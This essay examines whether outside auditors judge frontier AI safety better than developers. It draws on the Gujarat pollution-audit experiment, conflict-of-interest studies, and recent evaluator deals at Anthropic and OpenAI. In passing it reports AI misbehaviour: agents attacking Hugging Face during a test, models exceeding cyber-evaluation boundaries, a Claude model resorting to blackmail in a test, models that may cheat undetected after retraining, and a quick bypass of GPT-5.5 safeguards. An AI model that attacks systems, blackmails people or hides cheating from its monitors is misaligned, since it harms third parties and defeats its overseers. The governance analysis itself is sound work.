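An early version of Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, but Anthropic didn't announce the model until 7 April. People who debated the policy in February therefore didn't know what the people who wrote it knew about the next model. The timing doesn't show that the model prompted the rewrite, which must have taken some time to prepare.

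In version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic later narrowed its threshold for dangerous help with new biological and chemical weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi explains that the old wording covered a model that could significantly help people who want to use such weapons. The new wording covers only a model that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. The blogger argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that it assumes a shortage of experts is the only obstacle that counts. Anthropic correctly calls the change a revision in the new policy, but called it a clarification in the system card for Opus 4.8.

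The change matters for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it put the model below the threshold because the model's failures "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise", which is almost the new wording. It is harder to tell whether the model would have been below the threshold under the old wording, because a model can help someone significantly without replacing an expert.

A company sometimes has good reasons to revise a threshold. It wrote the first version before the relevant systems existed, so some of its guesses about what makes a weapon hard to build were bound to be wrong. Despite the criticism, thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 and that every other company's system was worse. But a company that changes a threshold just as models approach it should expect suspicion, even if the new threshold is better. An outsider could check for bias by recording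 whether each change made the threshold easier or harder to cross, and how close the newest model was at the time.

### Half a million model cards

The few frontier developers publish unusually long documents. Hugging Face hosts models from thousands of other developers, and many of these models have a model card, a page on which the developer describes the model and its limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 cards in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, compared with 17.3% of the 32,111 cards in a collection from October 2022.

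About 85% of those sections either left the standard template unfilled or referred the reader to another card, so only about 2% of all the cards gave any real information about risk. After Rao and colleagues removed the copies, 2,672 cards remained.

The number of cards grew more than fourteenfold between the two dates, and many newcomers may have been students or hobbyists posting small variations on existing models, so the fall from 17.3% to 14% doesn't show that developers had become more careless. The figures are evidence about what people do when nobody makes them assess risks, but they are weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

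Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers listed with 869 harmful incidents in a public database, and with risks proposed by academic researchers. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety failures and bias, which account for more than half of the recorded harms. Researchers concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to people's control over their own lives, which account for less than 15%. By this measure, developers' concerns matched the recorded harms better than researchers' did. But both groups paid too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, the largest category of incidents.

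That pattern makes sense if builders know their machines better than they know the people who will use them. But the comparison has an important weakness: the database consists of incidents that journalists reported, so it can't include harms that nobody noticed or catastrophes that haven't happened. A warning about losing control of a superintelligence would match no incident in the database until it was too late to act on. Rao and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the risks, and its sorting matched their own for 84% of a sample of 50.

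### Why the known failures don't give an error rate

Outsiders can't calculate how often developers' safety verdicts turn out to be wrong, because they don't know how many verdicts there were or how many were wrong. Developers don't publish every internal decision that a sandbox is secure or a training run can continue. It is also unclear what to count. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one failure, as about 700 misbehaving agents, or as several separate decisions to carry on between May and July.

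The known failures are also an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI's agents were discovered because they attacked a company that was monitoring its own systems and then set off an alarm at OpenAI. Less conspicuous agents might have gone unnoticed. Disclosure biases the sample further, because companies that publish more of their failures look worse. Suppose one company has ten serious failures, finds eight and publishes all eight, while another has forty, finds ten and publishes two. Anyone who counts disclosures will think the first company is four times as dangerous, although the second had four times as many failures.

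A fall in the number of incidents can be misleading too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises reviewers to study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. If a company retrains a model every time it catches the model cheating, the number of recorded incidents may fall because the model has stopped cheating, or because it now cheats only in ways that the company's software doesn't detect.

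A method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could help estimate how many incidents a company and an outside investigator both missed. Suppose a company's staff find 20 incidents in its records, and an investigator who searches the same records independently finds 12, of which 8 are also on the company's list. The company found two thirds of the investigator's incidents. If it also found two thirds of all incidents, there were 30 altogether, including 6 on neither list. Incidents that are hard for one searcher to find are usually hard for the other too, so the true number would probably be higher than 30.

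## Whether outside reviewers judge better

Mistakes by AI companies justify handing their safety judgements to outsiders only if the outsiders would do better. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments can validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. But reviewers may also have something to gain from a favourable verdict, and some of the best evidence of how much that matters comes from research on factory pollution in India.

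### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The scheme has safeguards on paper, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

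In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the safeguards hardly worked. They sent other engineers, unannounced, to measure the same pollutants at the same plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one would typically have cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

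With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, so the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

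False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came mostly from plants far above it, which faced the harshest penalties.

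Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the new system didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the money mattered, but they didn't randomise that step separately.

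AI audits would be harder to reform in this way. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit on smoke. A second tester can also repeat a test of whether a model writes working malware, but nobody can repeat a measurement to check a claim that the risk of misalignment is low. The Gujarat regulator could also punish offenders. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off.

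### Honest reviewers and disclosed conflicts

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their reports were false, but even reviewers who want to be accurate may favour whoever hired them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The gap is modest, but nobody was really paying these auditors to approve anything. They also had unusually good reasons to be strict, because they had all come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction.

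In a second experiment, volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Each agent then privately estimated what the company was worth, with a $3 bonus for coming close to an expert valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Agents paid a flat fee were not clearly less biased than those who shared in their client's profit. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right. A flat fee may therefore do little to reduce bias in reviewers who still think of the AI company as their client.

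A simpler remedy is for reviewers to disclose their conflicts of interest so that readers can make allowances for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can make the advice worse. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, students guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from other students who had examined it closely. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested $16.48. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested $20.16 if their conflict was secret and $24.16 if the guesser knew about it. Disclosure more than doubled the gap between what these advisers privately believed and what they said, from $3.32 to over $7.

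In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect the other person to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned.

Other researchers have found that disclosure helps when people can find out how good the advice was, or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas real advisers with a conflict often believe what they say. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but AI safety does look more like the situation he and Banker describe. A reader can't easily tell a biased verdict of "low risk" from an unbiased one, and may never get the feedback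 that would reveal the bias. Knowing about a conflict still helps readers decide which reviewer to believe, but they won't know how far to adjust the verdict.

### Five questions about any reviewer

These studies suggest asking who picks the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, who re-checks the review, and who can stop the work if the review finds problems. Under the ordinary Gujarat system, auditors could measure whatever they needed to and the regulator could close a plant. But the audits were still nearly useless, because the plants picked and paid the auditors and almost nobody re-checked the readings.

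In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed ways to address most of these problems for AI. They want auditors to see the inside of models, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would face a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

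Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what the company says about itself. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Audit reports would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, but the proposal mainly gives auditors the power to inform rather than to stop anything.

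In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go beyond ordinary outside testing by letting evaluators work inside the companies. Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence". A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, then cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, though it kept the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it would redact only confidential information.

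Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a cut was justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its permission to publish.

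Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. By that standard, Faculty shouldn't have the job, even if its staff are good at it.

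OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey METR had proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

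Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. That is much better than a silent cut, though readers would have to guess what the employee had said.

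The voluntary White House accord of 29 September encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that nobody had settled who would fund these evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

The European Commission can examine general-purpose AI models without the developer's consent. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from developers, evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so, and impose fines. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine it for refusing. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. Legal powers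 also do little good if the regulator lets the company do the checking, as the FAA partly did with Boeing.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer may see | Who re-checks | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gujarat audits | The plant | The plant | Whatever it needs to measure pollution | Almost nobody | The regulator |
| Gujarat experiment, 2009–2010 | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The same | Independent engineers | The regulator |
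| *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal | Companies, with limits on shopping around | Not settled | Models, records and staff | An "auditor of auditors" | Mainly the company |
| Anthropic and METR, since October 2026 | Anthropic | Apparently METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Nobody formally | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and Faculty, announced September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Promised access like an employee's | Nobody formally | Anthropic |
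| OpenAI's four pilots, agreed November 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | Material agreed for each project | Nobody formally | OpenAI |
| White House accord, voluntary | The company | Left open | Left open | Left open | The company |
| European Commission, powers since August 2026 | The Commission | The Commission | Documents and the model | EU courts, for fines | The Commission, within the EU market |

The new agreements mainly expand what reviewers may see. The companies still pick the reviewers and decide whether to stop. The Gujarat experiment changed who picked, paid and re-checked the auditors, but not what the auditors had access to.

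### What a few outsiders can find

Outside reviewers may not need to know much about a system to find a fault in it, although the main objection to relying on them is that the builders know it better. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute took only six hours to find a way around an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, but couldn't properly check the final version. An outsider's warning usually deserves more weight than an outsider's all-clear, because one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, while showing that it will hold takes much more time and access.

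Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that good access is enough for a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

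A small team can still catch many problems by checking at random. Suppose a company has misdescribed ten of its safety decisions, and reviewers examine a random fifth of all its decisions closely enough to spot any error. They would have about an 11% chance of missing all ten (0.8 to the tenth power). If the company had misdescribed just one decision, they would have an 80% chance of missing it. Random checks can therefore catch a company that often misdescribes its decisions, but will probably miss a single disastrous mistake. They also work only if the reviewers choose the sample. METR can set its own priorities within the OpenAI training run it is studying, but it can't freely choose other runs to examine.

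### Reviewers who need to be invited back

A Gujarat plant could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. An AI company can similarly drop a strict evaluator by not renewing its access, even if the evaluator takes no money from the company. A non-profit that exists to study frontier models has little to study without the developers' cooperation. Reuters saw a contract that let a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers have a real interest in secrecy, since an evaluator could carry valuable secrets to a rival. But readers sometimes need the same information to judge the risk.

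The employees who talk to evaluators also depend on the company. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious about what they tell METR or Apollo.

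METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that an evaluator can publish embarrassing findings and still get more work from the same company. That is encouraging, although OpenAI had already admitted responsibility for the attack. Revealing a serious problem that nobody outside the company had heard of would be a harder test.

### The same small circle

Many of the reviewers come from the same small community as the people who build advanced AI. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing organisation AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The same few organisations also keep getting the work. In July 2025 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its independent testers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). METR and Apollo were among the four testers it chose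 in November 2026. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for more audits, and their organisations may get that work.

This doesn't make the proposal wrong. Few people know how to examine a frontier model, and someone who has worked at OpenAI has a better idea of where to look than a stranger. Former employees can also be severe critics, as Balesni has been. But friendships and shared assumptions could make reviewers miss what builders miss, and working in the company's offices might make that worse. In Moore and colleagues' third experiment, agents who never met their client were less biased on average than those who did, though the difference could have been due to chance.

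Evaluators may also lean towards alarm, since worry about AI increases demand for their work. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the AI Security Institute criticised tests of whether models secretly work against their users. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. One of the best-known results of this kind, in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail, came from researchers at Anthropic. Insiders and outsiders both often use weak methods, so changing who runs a test won't fix it.

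### When the reviewers' own tests go wrong

Outside testers can lose control of a model too. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of recent cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. It blamed the incidents on the models' growing abilities combined with how the tests were configured and controlled.

That is OpenAI's explanation, and OpenAI has an interest in how much people blame its models rather than somebody else's test. But OpenAI also says the partners identified the incidents themselves, which counts in their favour. The incidents also show that a test can be dangerous whoever runs it. Adding reviewers gives more chances to catch a builder's mistake, but each reviewer's precautions have to work. If five outside groups each test a powerful model with its safeguards lowered, there are five more places from which it might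 escape.

Nobody has measured whether outsiders judge frontier models more accurately than builders do. Apollo's work at OpenAI may provide a small test. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers and that models haven't tried to do so inside the company. The assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, so readers may be able to compare two verdicts on the same models. If Apollo agrees with OpenAI, both may be right, or both may have missed the same thing in the same evidence. Readers would learn more from a disagreement, if Apollo can publish enough of its reasons for others to check.
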